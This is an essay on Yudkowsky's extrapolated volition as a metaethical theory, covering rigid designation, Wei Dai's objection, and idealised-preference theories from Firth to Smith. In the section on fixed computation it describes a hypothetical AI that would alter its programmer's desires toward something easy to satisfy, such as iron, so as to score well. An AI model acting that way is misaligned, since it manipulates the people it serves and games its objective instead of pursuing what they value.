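# Extrapolated Volition in Metaethics: Cognitivism, Realism and Internalism

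## What extrapolated volition is and the terms used to classify it

Extrapolated volition (EV) is a theory about what the word "right" refers to, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the usual example, a friend asks you to bring some orange juice, but you open the refrigerator and find lemonade and no orange juice. You guess that your friend would ask for lemonade if they knew this, so you bring lemonade. In a small way, you have extrapolated your friend's volition. You used your model of how your friend decides things to predict what they would want if they had better information, and you acted on that prediction.

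EV applies the same procedure to moral questions, with the person asking in the friend's place. When someone asks "What is right?", the question, insofar as it means anything, is about what that person's present way of making decisions would favour after certain improvements. The question can have an answer even if nobody carries out the improvements, just as it can be true that your friend would want lemonade even if they never look in the refrigerator. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, the fullest statement of the theory, states this more exactly using a logical function that takes possible states of the world as its inputs. This refinement becomes important when we ask what happens to rightness if someone's values change, but the looser version is enough to start with.

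EV is mainly a theory in metaethics, despite the words "normative moral theory" in that title. Normative ethics is the study of which things are good or right. Metaethics covers what sort of property goodness or rightness is, what moral words mean, and whether moral sentences can be true. EV is an account of what would make a list of right acts correct, and it doesn't supply the list itself.

Arbital was an online reference work similar to Wikipedia. Its entry on EV is undated but very probably comes from about 2015–2017. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, by the team behind LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Arbital's material, dates the writing of Yudkowsky and others on Arbital to about those years, and the project ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The entry may have been edited later, since Arbital's companion entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition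 (alignment target)*, contains an addition from 2023 signed with Yudkowsky's initials.

### The three directions of extrapolation

Philosophers call a specified improvement of this kind an idealisation. Yudkowsky's version, for a single person, has three parts.

The simplest improvement is in knowledge. The improved person has more true beliefs about the facts and about what would follow from each choice. The lemonade case is one example, and an older one appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In an obvious sense, Fred wants box B even though he asked for box A, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for wanting in that sense.

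The improved person has also had time to hear more of the possible arguments and judge which are valid. If you want revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time would lead you to drop the idea, your extrapolated volition does not include the revenge. Arbital adds the condition that the arguments must not be "hacking" your brain. A pattern of rotating spirals might change your mind about something, but nobody would want to count that as learning what is right.

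The last direction is reflectivity, which means more knowledge of oneself and, to some degree, more self-control. You may believe that you want to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of your heart. If you could read a printout of your own emotions, you would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and you would change your mind. (Self-control is the murkier half of this. Some parts of a person would have to control others, and Arbital leaves open which parts should get to do so.)

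The second and third directions involve a much bolder claim than the first. Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along, and the new information only corrects his guess about which box that is. The would-be avenger comes to want something different during the conversation, and the claim is that his later want shows what was right all along. In 2004 Yudkowsky gave a rough measure of this, which he called distance. You would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation if somebody explained it to you. A medium-distance one would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after extended education and argument, and your present self would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He also warned against acting on anything but the short kind in everyday life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should not act on the extrapolation, since people are bad at extrapolating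 one another and too fond of interfering with other people "for their own good". This warning is about how to treat Fred, and it leaves open the possibility that he is wrong about what is right. EV needs that possibility.

### EV and coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a better-known relative of EV, is a proposal about what an extremely advanced AI should do. It is the subject of the 2004 paper, where Yudkowsky describes it, "in poetic terms", as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together". Here "we" means humankind. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition and act where the results agree.

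Whether people "agree" depends on how strong and clear their wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. The proposal deliberately requires less agreement to keep humanity out of some narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. In the example from Arbital, nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the 2004 design calls for the system to fail visibly and safely rather than guess.

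EV concerns what one person means by "right" at one moment, so none of this is part of it. It has no clause about agreement between people, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds a computer.

One can therefore accept CEV and reject EV. Arbital sketches four lines of conversation that are supposed to end in CEV, and only one of them depends on the meaning of "right". The most down-to-earth of the others is the fairness argument that doing what everyone would predictably agree on, if they knew what the AI knew, is "just about the least jerky thing you can do". Another is an argument from prior agreement, which Arbital illustrates with two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but both could accept an AI with a sound method for weighing evidence, because they can agree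 on the question while expecting different answers. People with rival moral views might accept CEV for a similar reason. Somebody who thinks that no act is ever really right or wrong might also accept it, simply to avoid a fight over who controls the machine. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents the proposal as an alternative to programming an AI with any specific normative theory. That description would be odd if one had to accept a particular account of rightness before accepting CEV.

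It is equally coherent to hold that EV is the correct account of "right" but that CEV is a bad thing to build, perhaps only because it is too hard. (Arbital advises against CEV as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI and recommends a system with a limited task.) The two can also conflict in principle, as in Arbital's "selfish bastards" problem. In this case, 90% of people would, even after any reasonable extrapolation, endorse a world in which they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. The AI's sponsors are among the other 10% and, after extrapolation, would find this abhorrent. CEV over all of humanity would then produce an outcome that is wrong in the sense that EV gives to the word "wrong" when the sponsors use it. Arbital suggests giving the extrapolated sponsors an up-or-down vote on the result before the AI acts on it. Such a vote would have no purpose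 if CEV's output and the sponsors' "right" were the same thing by definition.

### The main positions in metaethics

Most of the terms used to classify EV can be explained with the sentence "Murder is wrong". Two introductory surveys use it as an example: Muehlhauser's *What is Metaethics?* (2011) and *Metaethical Theories*, a chapter in the textbook *Ethics for A-Level*.

Non-cognitivists hold that someone who says "Murder is wrong" has not said anything true or false. The philosopher A. J. Ayer thought such sentences express emotion, so this one amounts to something like "Murder? Yuck!" Prescriptivists take it as a command, "Don't murder!" Cognitivists hold instead that the speaker is expressing a belief, and that the sentence is true or false just as a news report that a defendant entered a courthouse is true or false.

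Cognitivism leaves open whether any moral belief is ever correct. Error theorists are cognitivists who think that none is. They think "Murder is wrong" is false because it ascribes the property of wrongness to murder, and nothing has that property. Muehlhauser compares this to the atheist's view that people who make claims about gods mean to state facts, but there are no such facts. He adds that error theorists reject only sentences that presuppose a moral property, so they can accept "Murder is not wrong" as true, since they think murder is neither wrong nor right.

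Suppose instead that "Murder is wrong" is true. Something presumably makes it true, and naturalists and non-naturalists disagree about what. Naturalists think it is an ordinary fact of the kind that science and logic deal with. A utilitarian who defines moral goodness by the amount of happiness that acts produce is a naturalist in this sense, because psychology could in principle study everything about happiness. Non-naturalists think the wrongness of murder is a further fact that no science could discover, and they tend to say that we know it by intuition.

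Moral realism is the hardest of these terms to define. In a thin sense, a realist is anyone who thinks that some moral sentences are true. The stricter definition in *Metaethical Theories* also requires moral properties to exist independently of human minds, just as the temperature of Lake Ontario doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. Muehlhauser's survey has a separate category, "weak cognitivism", for views on which moral sentences are true or false because our considered opinions determine the moral facts. At first sight, EV might belong there.

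Internalism refers to several claims that link morality to motivation. One is that nobody can sincerely judge murder to be wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to murder.

### The labels Arbital gives to EV

Arbital places EV among these positions with five labels:

- Cognitivist. Moral propositions can be true or false, and a person can believe that something is right and be mistaken, as Fred was mistaken about the box.
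- Naturalist. Moral propositions are not irreducible, and they do not rest on any non-natural property of the world. Brains are natural things, and so are facts about what a brain's way of deciding would favour under given conditions.
- Externalist. Arbital's test case is an imagined AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. However intelligent it is, no moral argument will move it, and its indifference is not a mistake in its reasoning. It does what is "clippy", in Arbital's word, and has no quarrel with us about what is right. The thesis that EV rejects here is that a valid moral argument must move every mind that makes no mistake. That is a different claim from the example of internalism above, which is about people who do make moral judgements.
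- Reductionist. Rightness comes down to something that one could potentially compute. Given where the theory came from this is no accident: Yudkowsky wanted a question that one could put to a machine, and the bare word "right" is not such a question.
- More synthetic than analytic. An analytic truth is one that we can find by reflecting on what our words mean, such as that bachelors are unmarried, and a synthetic truth needs more than that. We have no prior knowledge of the exact state of our own minds, and far too little computing power to finish the extrapolation, so pondering the word "right" will not tell us what our extrapolated volitions contain.

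The last label is slightly at odds with the definition of EV, in which the function we ask about is "analytically identical" to the result of the extrapolation. The two statements probably concern different things. The meaning of "right" is supposed to imply that the word refers to the result of extrapolation, even if seeing this takes a lot of thought. But whether it is right to eat cows, for example, depends on what the extrapolation would yield, which nobody can work out from the meaning of a word. The theory has both analytic and synthetic parts, so Arbital's qualified label, "more synthetic" than analytic, seems about right.

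A sixth label, moral realism, is missing from the list but appears earlier in the same entry, where Arbital claims to have "rescued" both cognitivism and moral realism. It explains moral realism as there being "a fact of the matter out there about how right something is". This is the most disputed of the six labels. EV easily meets the thin definition of realism, provided that the extrapolation gives any definite answers at all. It is much harder to argue that EV meets the textbook's definition, because EV picks out the moral facts through a particular person's mind, and "out there" does not obviously describe such facts.

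## Rightness as the output of a fixed logical function

Arbital's exact definition of EV identifies rightness with a logical function, which stays the same whatever happens to anyone's brain. If what is right were simply whatever a person's improved decision-making would favour, a drug or a blow to the head could change what is right by changing the person. The function also gives EV an answer to the older question of what kind of thing rightness could be if it is neither supernatural nor something physicists will ever find.

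### The intuitions that EV tries to keep

Arbital describes EV as an attempt to "rescue" what people ordinarily believe about right and wrong, by analogy with heat. Someone who values warmth and then learns that physics has no basic substance called heat can still value warmth, which was always the disordered motion of molecules. To rescue rightness in the same way, we need a list of the beliefs that a good account should preserve.

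People can think something is right and be mistaken. If several people divide a pie unevenly, the division may be unfair even though none of them has noticed. People can also learn what is right. Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the essay in which he first set out his theory, gives the example of our ancestors, who thought that they should enslave defeated enemies and were wrong.

Another belief concerns a pill that would make you think it right to murder 12-year-olds in secret. You shouldn't reason that although you will murder children after taking it, this will be all right by then, so it's a great pill. The pill would change your opinion about what is right without changing what is right.

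The philosopher William Frankena listed things that are good in themselves, including life, health, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. We could be wrong about some of them, but we don't seem so confused that the correct list might contain only "make as many paperclips as possible". A rule like "adopt whichever test of rightness leads to the most paperclips" seems just as implausible.

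Yudkowsky defends this last belief by arguing against his younger self, who thought he knew nothing about morality. That younger self would still have refused to accept "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" as the whole of morality, and his refusal relied on some knowledge of what morality is. *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), an earlier essay in the same series, argues in computer science terms that if you know nothing at all about morality, no procedure is more likely than any other to compute it. This is a good argument, but it shows only that we know something about what "morality" means. An error theorist can agree, just as someone can know what "witch" means and deny that witches exist.

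### The argument against rightness tags

The simplest way to keep every belief on the list is to suppose that right acts carry a label. Arbital compares this label to an XML tag, a marker that programmers attach to a piece of text, except that the label is non-natural and nothing simpler explains it. We detect the labels imperfectly, so we can be wrong about them and can learn. Drugging a brain doesn't change the labels, and paperclips don't have one. Arbital gives five separate objections to this view, which non-naturalists would answer in different ways.

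The bluntest is that there are no such tags. This assumes what a non-naturalist like David Enoch would deny, since he argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that irreducible moral facts are part of what exists. Derek Parfit could accept it, and on this point he is closer to EV. In *On What Matters* (2011) he holds that some moral truths are irreducible but, like mathematical truths, don't require any strange objects in the world.

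A more interesting objection is that swapping the tags around shouldn't make it good to murder children. Yudkowsky develops it in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), starting from a familiar argument about God. Slaughtering babies wouldn't be good even if God commanded it, so goodness doesn't come from God's commands. Yudkowsky extends this to everything physical. If a stone tablet contained the moral law, recarving it wouldn't make slaughtering babies good either. He concludes that what is right must be a logical matter, because we can't coherently imagine a world in which a logical truth is false.

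This works against gods and tablets, but most non-naturalists don't think that anyone could swap the tags. G. E. Moore, the best-known of them, held that a thing's intrinsic value depends solely on its intrinsic nature, so two exactly similar things can't differ in value. Moore still needs to explain why the tags can't be swapped. EV has an easy explanation, since a function always gives the same output for the same input. But Yudkowsky's last step needs more argument, because a truth can be impossible to imagine otherwise without being a truth of logic. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything other than H2O, but nobody thinks that we can know this by logic alone.

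Two of the objections are that brains couldn't perceive the tags even if the tags existed, and that there is no obvious story about how humans could have evolved to care about them. Many non-naturalists would agree that we don't perceive moral facts, but say we know them by reflection, as we know mathematics. A defender of EV can't object that irreducible facts have no effect on our brains, because logical functions don't affect our brains either. But we have some idea of how a brain can carry out a function, and no comparable idea of how reflection would give it knowledge of irreducible rightness.

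Enoch grants that natural selection did not select for true moral beliefs. He argues that it did push us towards valuing survival, and that because survival is in fact good, our moral beliefs came out roughly correct. The weakness in this argument is that he has to assume a moral belief, that survival is good, to show that our moral beliefs are reliable. EV has less of a coincidence to explain, because what we care about determines which function we mean.

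The remaining objection is that even if the tags existed, we would have no obvious reason to care about them. *The Meaning of Right* asks why you should pay attention to value tags if you found them on electrons. Parfit would reject the question, since a truth about what we have most reason to do doesn't need a further reason to support it. Someone could also ask why we should care about the output of a function, so this objection doesn't favour EV until that question has an answer.

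### Counting apples

Arbital suggests that rightness is a property like the number of apples on a table. A table can have six apples on it even though none of them has a tag that says "6" and grinding up the table and the apples wouldn't produce a particle of sixness. Rightness would likewise be the output of a function, but a much more complicated one than "count the apples on the table".

*Mixed Reference* (2012), the essay just before *By Which It May Be Judged*, goes through a slightly harder case in detail. One pile has two apples and another has three, and Yudkowsky says that the two numbers multiplied together make six. There are only five apples, so the six isn't on the table. It isn't a matter of pure mathematics either, since someone could make the statement false by eating an apple. To check it, we do the following:

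1. We pick out the table, which we can do because light from it causes our experience of seeing it.
2. We sort what is on it into apples and other things. Apples aren't basic objects in physics, but neither are aeroplanes, and it is still true that a Boeing 747 has wings.
3. We go from apple to apple in each pile, marking each one so that we don't count it twice.
4. We multiply the two totals. The Peano axioms, which are the standard axioms for the whole numbers, settle what the answer has to be.

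The statement is true if applying these operations to the physical state of the table gives six. Yudkowsky's broader thesis is that only physical facts, logical facts and mixtures of the two can make a statement true. He presents this as a project that still needs a lot of work, and it has to cover moral statements too.

Yudkowsky's first moral example is fairness. Three people come upon a pie at the same moment, in a place nobody owns, and none of them has worked for it. He thinks the function for "fair" then reduces to equal division, so each person gets a third. It doesn't always reduce to that. If two of the three must starve and the pie can save only one, he thinks it would be a mistake to cut it in three rather than draw lots. The function for "right" is far bigger. Its output depends on whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and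 many other things. The function also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind about what to consider. Nobody can write it all down, just as nobody can list their own neurons.

We can use a function that we can't write down. *The Meaning of Right* gives the example of a person who can't count but whose brain automatically registers the remainder when you divide the number of objects in a group by five. To this person, 17 objects look the same in one respect as 2 objects do. They have a word for this look, and they probably think it is an extra physical attribute, like electric charge. Although they are wrong about that, the 17 objects do have the property, and the person can misjudge it if they only glance at a group. Yudkowsky thinks the feeling of rightness works in much the same way, with our brains computing something and presenting it to us as a simple quality of the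 act.

Changing your brain doesn't change how many apples are on the table. There are still six if a drug makes you see seven, or if it makes your brain stop counting the apples and estimate their weight instead. Your brain is still a source of evidence about the number. In an example from Arbital, you ask a superintelligence how many grains of sand you would think were on a beach if you knew everything it knew and could think very fast. Its answer would tell you how many grains there are, even though your brain doesn't determine that number.

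EV is meant to treat extrapolation this way, but other people can count the sand on a beach, and they can agree on what counting is without examining your brain. With rightness, your brain is the source of both the question and the evidence about the answer. Some of its dispositions must belong to the function and others must be errors in carrying it out, and we have no axioms for deciding which are which.

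Mathematical elegance, another of Yudkowsky's examples, is probably a fairer comparison. His sense of elegance responds to proofs that are unexpectedly short or surprisingly general. As with the apples, if someone rewired him to get that feeling from proofs with a lot of vowels, those proofs wouldn't become elegant, and his feeling would now be about vowels. But he concedes that with a different mathematical background he would have had somewhat different standards, so "elegance" seems to refer to a cluster of similar functions rather than one exact function. If "right" is like this, it can firmly exclude paperclips and still leave some hard questions without a single answer.

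### How a mind fixes the function without controlling its output

EV combines two claims that look inconsistent at first. What a speaker means by "right" depends on the speaker's mind, but what is right doesn't change when we imagine that mind changing.

*The Meaning of Right* reconciles them with a distinction between functions of one and two inputs. Let *R*(*m*, *x*) be the verdict on an act *x*, in its circumstances, that we get by extrapolating the mind *m*. This function needs both a mind and an act. Let *a* be the speaker's actual mind at the time of speaking. According to EV, the speaker's word "right" names the function

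*f*(*x*) = *R*(*a*, *x*),

which needs only an act, because the mind is already filled in. Now imagine that the speaker has taken the pill and has a different mind, *b*. To find out whether murder is right in that situation, we still compute *R*(*a*, *x*). We would get *R*(*b*, *x*) only if the word told us to look up whatever mind the speaker has in the situation we are imagining, and Yudkowsky's point is that it doesn't.

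*Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) gives a practical reason for specifying the mind in the function instead of leaving it as a variable. It describes a programmer who tries to build an AI that does what the programmer wants. The AI assigns a value of 20 to a future with 20 Xs and a programmer who weakly wants X, and 60 to a future with 30 Ys and a programmer who strongly wants Y. If X is hard to get, the AI does best by altering the programmer to want something easy to get, such as iron atoms, and then making a lot of iron. We don't judge futures this way. If we did, we would be glad to have someone make us want things that are easy to get.

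Yudkowsky also compares two calculators. When you press "2 + 3", one is built to calculate 2 + 3. The other is built to calculate what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks we are like the first calculator, though we can't inspect the workings of our own minds, so we can't say exactly what question we are asking.

One of his readers made the good objection that people sometimes change their desires to make them easier to satisfy. They take up ascetic philosophies, and they would be unlikely to refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. EV can allow for this. The function *f* presumably takes into account whether people enjoy what they drink, so changing someone's tastes changes the circumstances of the act and can change whether the act is right, but a pill can't replace *f* itself.

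The essay was a response to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarised Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected the summary, which is surprising because it sounds a lot like EV. Ord pressed him in the comments with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, and that "should" refers to the result of extrapolating that question, which might well be everyone's pleasure. Ord's summary gives the same result for Mary as she actually is, but a different one if we imagine her with another mind, since "what I would attempt" then naturally seems to mean what that other Mary would attempt.

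### Rigid designation

On this view, "right" is a rigid designator, the term Saul Kripke introduced in *Naming and Necessity* for an expression that keeps its actual referent when we use it to describe other possible situations. "The inventor of bifocals" is not rigid, because it would have applied to somebody else if that person had invented bifocals. The name "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, so we still use it to refer to Franklin when we describe that situation.

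Suppose the speaker now says "Secret murder is right", first about the present situation and then about an imagined one in which they have taken the pill. Suppose also that the pill changes the speaker's mind so thoroughly that even the extrapolated version of the altered mind favours secret murder.

| How we read "right" | Present self | Self after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidly: the function that the speaker's actual mind picks out | False | False |
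| Non-rigidly: the function that the speaker's mind in each situation picks out | False | True |

The bottom right-hand cell is the one that would make it a great pill. The rigid reading gets rid of it.

This matters only if the pill is thorough. A weaker pill might change your opinion about murder, but you would change it back after learning some facts and hearing some arguments. In that case murder is still wrong under *R*(*b*, *x*), and both readings make the sentence false. Idealisation alone therefore explains much of the ordinary intuition about pills, and rigidity is needed only for changes that would survive it.

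Both rows of the table also describe what the sentence means when the speaker says it now. If someone takes the thorough pill and then says "Secret murder is right", their statement is true, because EV ties the word "right" to the speaker's mind at that moment, and the word now refers to a new function. We can still say that they do wrong, and Arbital describes them as wanting something other than what is right. But they aren't mistaken about the subject they are now discussing.

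David Lewis considered the same device in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). His theory, roughly, is that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, where the ideal conditions involve imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. This seems to imply that if our dispositions had been different, different things would have been valuable. One can avoid the implication by making the theory rigid, so that it refers to what we are *actually* disposed to value. Lewis was unimpressed. He thought that this mainly made it harder for people to express their worry about the contingency of value, without removing the worry. The case of the speaker who has already taken the pill suggests that he had a point. Rigidity gives the right answer to "Would murder be right if I wanted it?", but we can rephrase the worry as "Would I have meant something else by 'right'?",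 and the answer to that is yes. (EV is also narrower than Lewis's theory in one way, since Lewis talks about what "we" would value and EV starts from one person at one moment.)

Yudkowsky doesn't like the label. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he says that he cares about fairness, not the word "fair", and that someone who associates the word with something else isn't saying anything false. His view also doesn't allow "designation" as a third ingredient alongside physics and logic. But the label doesn't require one. It describes how we evaluate a word in imagined situations, and Arbital's statement of EV describes the same behaviour without using the term.

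His dislike of it makes more sense given what he thinks the dispute is about. In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a LessWrong discussion that predates the 2012 essays, he distinguishes what causes us to save babies from what makes saving them right. The cause includes the physical fact that human brains respond to certain considerations. The justification is that babies should live and be happy, and it doesn't involve human brains. Another participant cites Yudkowsky's *No License To Be Human* (2008) for the same point, and reads it as defining morality as a computation that humans happen to carry out rather than as whatever humans value. One critic in the thread accepts that "right" is rigid but still asks why we should single out this function rather than one of the many others. Rigidity can't answer that question, because it applies only after we have chosen a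 function.

### Wei Dai's objection

This account assumes that there is a function to refer to. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, a response to *By Which It May Be Judged*, Wei Dai (2012) doubts that this assumption is justified. He argues that moral reasoning doesn't resemble logical reasoning. A system of logic includes a way to check whether an argument is a proof, and if the system is consistent, nobody can later prove the opposite of what has been proved. Morality has nothing like this, and one moral argument regularly overturns another. For all we know, thinking hard about fairness may be just a random walk, in which a person who heard the same arguments in a different order or mood might reach entirely different conclusions.

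Dai allows that morality is logical in a harmless sense. A person's moral thinking is presumably some algorithm, and we can study algorithms with logic. But the same is true of literary criticism, so this gives us no reason to expect the algorithm to converge on one answer.

One commenter compared us to the Pythagoreans, who had no careful definition of number, quarrelled over whether irrational numbers exist, and may well have given different answers depending on how a problem was framed. Later mathematicians nevertheless showed that numbers can be reasoned about carefully, and perhaps we are at the same stage with morality. Dai answered that he had only claimed that we don't *yet* know how to reason carefully about morality, and that it might turn out to be impossible. He added that expecting a simple answer helps when looking for the correct formal theory of something, and that we can't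 expect one here if human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky believes.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, and the Pythagorean comparison doesn't really help EV. It shows that a subject people are confused about can have definite answers, but not that every such subject does.

Another commenter divides Yudkowsky's position into three claims: that precise versions of words like "fair" are reasonable candidates for what we mean by them, that these versions commit us to nothing beyond physics, logic and mathematics, and that it is useful to keep using moral terms once we have them. Dai said that if he granted the claim about meaning, he had no current objection to the other two. He doubts that our moral words and habits pick out a logical function, but he doesn't dispute the case against rightness tags or claim that a logical function would be the wrong kind of thing.

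Yudkowsky replied that he had not given a formal description of morality, and that his actual moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes other people share rather than to axioms. He claimed only that these reasons, and any idealised version of them, *have* a formal description. Dai asked whether this meant anything more than that moral thinking is an algorithm, and it is hard to see what more it means.

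A better reply in the same thread is that if someone writes a number on a note and puts the note in a box, the box contains a number even if nobody can find out which. Likewise, our inability to work out the function doesn't show that there isn't one. But this assumes that the note has only one number on it, which we have reason to doubt because the order of arguments may matter. If it does, the verdict depends on a third input, the order *o*, and we have *R*(*a*, *x*, *o*) instead of *R*(*a*, *x*). Fixing the speaker's mind then no longer gives us a function of the act alone.

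Yudkowsky had already recognized this problem in 2008. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he grants that hearing arguments in different orders might lead a person to settle on different values, and says that we can't simply assume that an ideal version of the person exists. He tentatively suggests considering all the orders together and looking at how far the results agree. He presents this mainly as a problem for people who want to build an AI, and thinks we needn't worry much about it in ordinary moral argument. The problem is harder to set aside in a theory of what "right" refers to, even if that may be good advice for arguing.

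The natural way to apply his solution to the word itself is to call an act right if it comes out right in every acceptable order, and wrong if it comes out wrong in every one. Secret murder and turning everyone into paperclips would very probably still be wrong. An act that comes out right in some orders and wrong in others would be neither. The number of such acts depends on how human minds respond to long sequences of arguments, which is unknown.

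## Idealised preferences in earlier ethical theory

EV belongs to a family of theories that explain value by the attitudes people would have if they were in a better position to form them. Arbital lists its closest academic relatives as the reflective equilibrium of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, which works differently enough to need separate treatment. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, put CEV in the same family, which they say philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories. Philosophers have been finding faults in these theories for decades, and several bear on whether EV's function has a definite output.

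The idea of idealised preferences goes back to the nineteenth century. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, partly credits John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which people prefer when fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick added that if we define "good" in terms of desire at all, we must mean what a person would desire with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

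### Five theories and EV

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) analyses moral statements in terms of the reactions of an imaginary observer. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, is consistent, has no interests or emotions directed at particular people, and is otherwise a normal human being. To call an act right is to say, roughly, that any such observer would approve of it, which can be true even if no such observer exists. Jason Kawall's *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups theories like Firth's with divine-command theories because both explain morality in terms of the responses of a certain kind of individual.

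In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a person's desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which is repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant available information. Someone who craves money because of a poor childhood might stop craving it after this treatment. The procedure involves no judgement about which desires are good, so even an odd desire would count as rational if it survived. Brandt proposed replacing the vague ordinary word "good" with this notion of rational desire. To account for morality, he added that a right act is one that would be allowed by the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in.

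Railton's advisor theory, from two 1986 papers, is about what is good for a person. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie. Moral rightness again requires a further step, since it depends on what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally.

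David Lewis identified valuing something with desiring to desire it. On this view, an addict may desire a drug intensely without valuing it, because they wish they didn't desire it.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that the desirable thing for us to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and a coherent set of desires. Smith designed the analysis partly to explain how a moral belief can motivate someone. He thinks that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there are no moral reasons of the kind we take ourselves to have. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro objects to treating responses to moral reasons like the perception of a colour, because a responsible person appreciates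 a moral reason in the light of many other moral considerations.

| Theory | Whose attitudes count | How they are improved | What it analyses | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Any ideal observer's | Full knowledge, vivid imagination, impartiality | Rightness | Absolutist and objectivist (his own labels) |
| Brandt | Each person's own | Repeated, vivid exposure to available information | Rational desire, then rightness | Naturalist, proposing a reformed definition |
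| Railton | Each person's own, directed at their actual self | Full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning | A person's good, then rightness | Naturalist and realist (his own labels) |
| Lewis | "Ours" | The fullest possible imagination | Value | Subjective and conditionally relativist (his own labels) |
| Smith | Those of fully rational people | True beliefs and coherent desires | Reasons for action, including moral ones | Cognitivist, and realist if rational people agree |
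| EV | The speaker's at one moment | Knowledge, arguments, self-knowledge and self-control | Rightness | Cognitivist, naturalist and realist (its author's labels) |

The labels in the last column vary more than the theories do. Kelley, in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, says Brandt and Railton broadly fit a type of theory that is realist in two senses: a moral claim can be false even if people believe it, and no finite checking procedure is guaranteed to settle it. EV is also realist in both senses, neither of which requires moral truth to be independent of what people would want after improvement.

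Unusually among the theories in the table, EV goes straight from one person's extrapolated decision-making to rightness. Firth makes his observer impartial by definition, and Brandt and Railton bring other people in through a separate step between what is good for someone and what is right. In EV, other people's interests count only because the speaker's function includes concern for them, which nearly everyone's does, although EV does not require it.

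### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a method for revising beliefs. Goodman described it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) as the way we justify rules of inference. We give up a rule if it allows an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it to adjust moral principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

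Using this method doesn't commit anybody to a theory of what makes moral judgements true. A non-naturalist can use it as the best available way to learn about irreducible moral facts, just as one can check a sum without thinking the checking makes the answer correct. The method becomes part of an analysis only if we add that a judgement is true *because* it would survive the process. Carlsmith (2021) draws this distinction in *On the limits of idealized values*, noting that some theorists treat the equilibrium as determining what is valuable and not merely indicating it.

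EV adds a claim of this kind, because it makes "right" refer to the outcome of extrapolation. Arbital's function takes as input our present values, the arguments that might change them, and the standards we would endorse for telling a valid argument from one that merely changes our minds. This looks a lot like reflective equilibrium in which the standards are also open to revision.

The extra claim makes it harder to say how the method should work. Suppose that a simple principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. If there is an independent truth, we should weigh simplicity against intuition in whichever way is most likely to find it. But if the equilibrium makes its own output true, we can't choose the weighting that way. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that we should use the standards that work in physics and mathematics, where we can test them. He asks why standards we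 adopted for their accuracy should apply to a subject with nothing to be accurate about. One could answer that we do care about simplicity in ethics, but that answer relies on our attitudes instead of the success of physics.

### Asking an advisor

Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. It seems more direct to ask what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself.

Improving someone can remove the circumstances that make an act sensible. In the example of Fred and the two boxes, a fully informed Fred would not pay a penny to find out which box has the diamond, since he already knows, but the actual Fred might have good reason to pay quite a lot. If we copy what the improved person would do in their own situation, we get the absurd result that nobody ever has a reason to learn anything. If we instead ask the improved Fred for advice, he can see that the actual Fred is ignorant and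 recommend that he pay, or just tell him about box B.

Smith later called these two approaches the example model and the advice model, and illustrated the difference with a case from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that if he goes near his opponent, he will hit him in the face with his racket. A calm and fully rational version of him would himself walk over and shake hands, but would want the actual player to go straight home.

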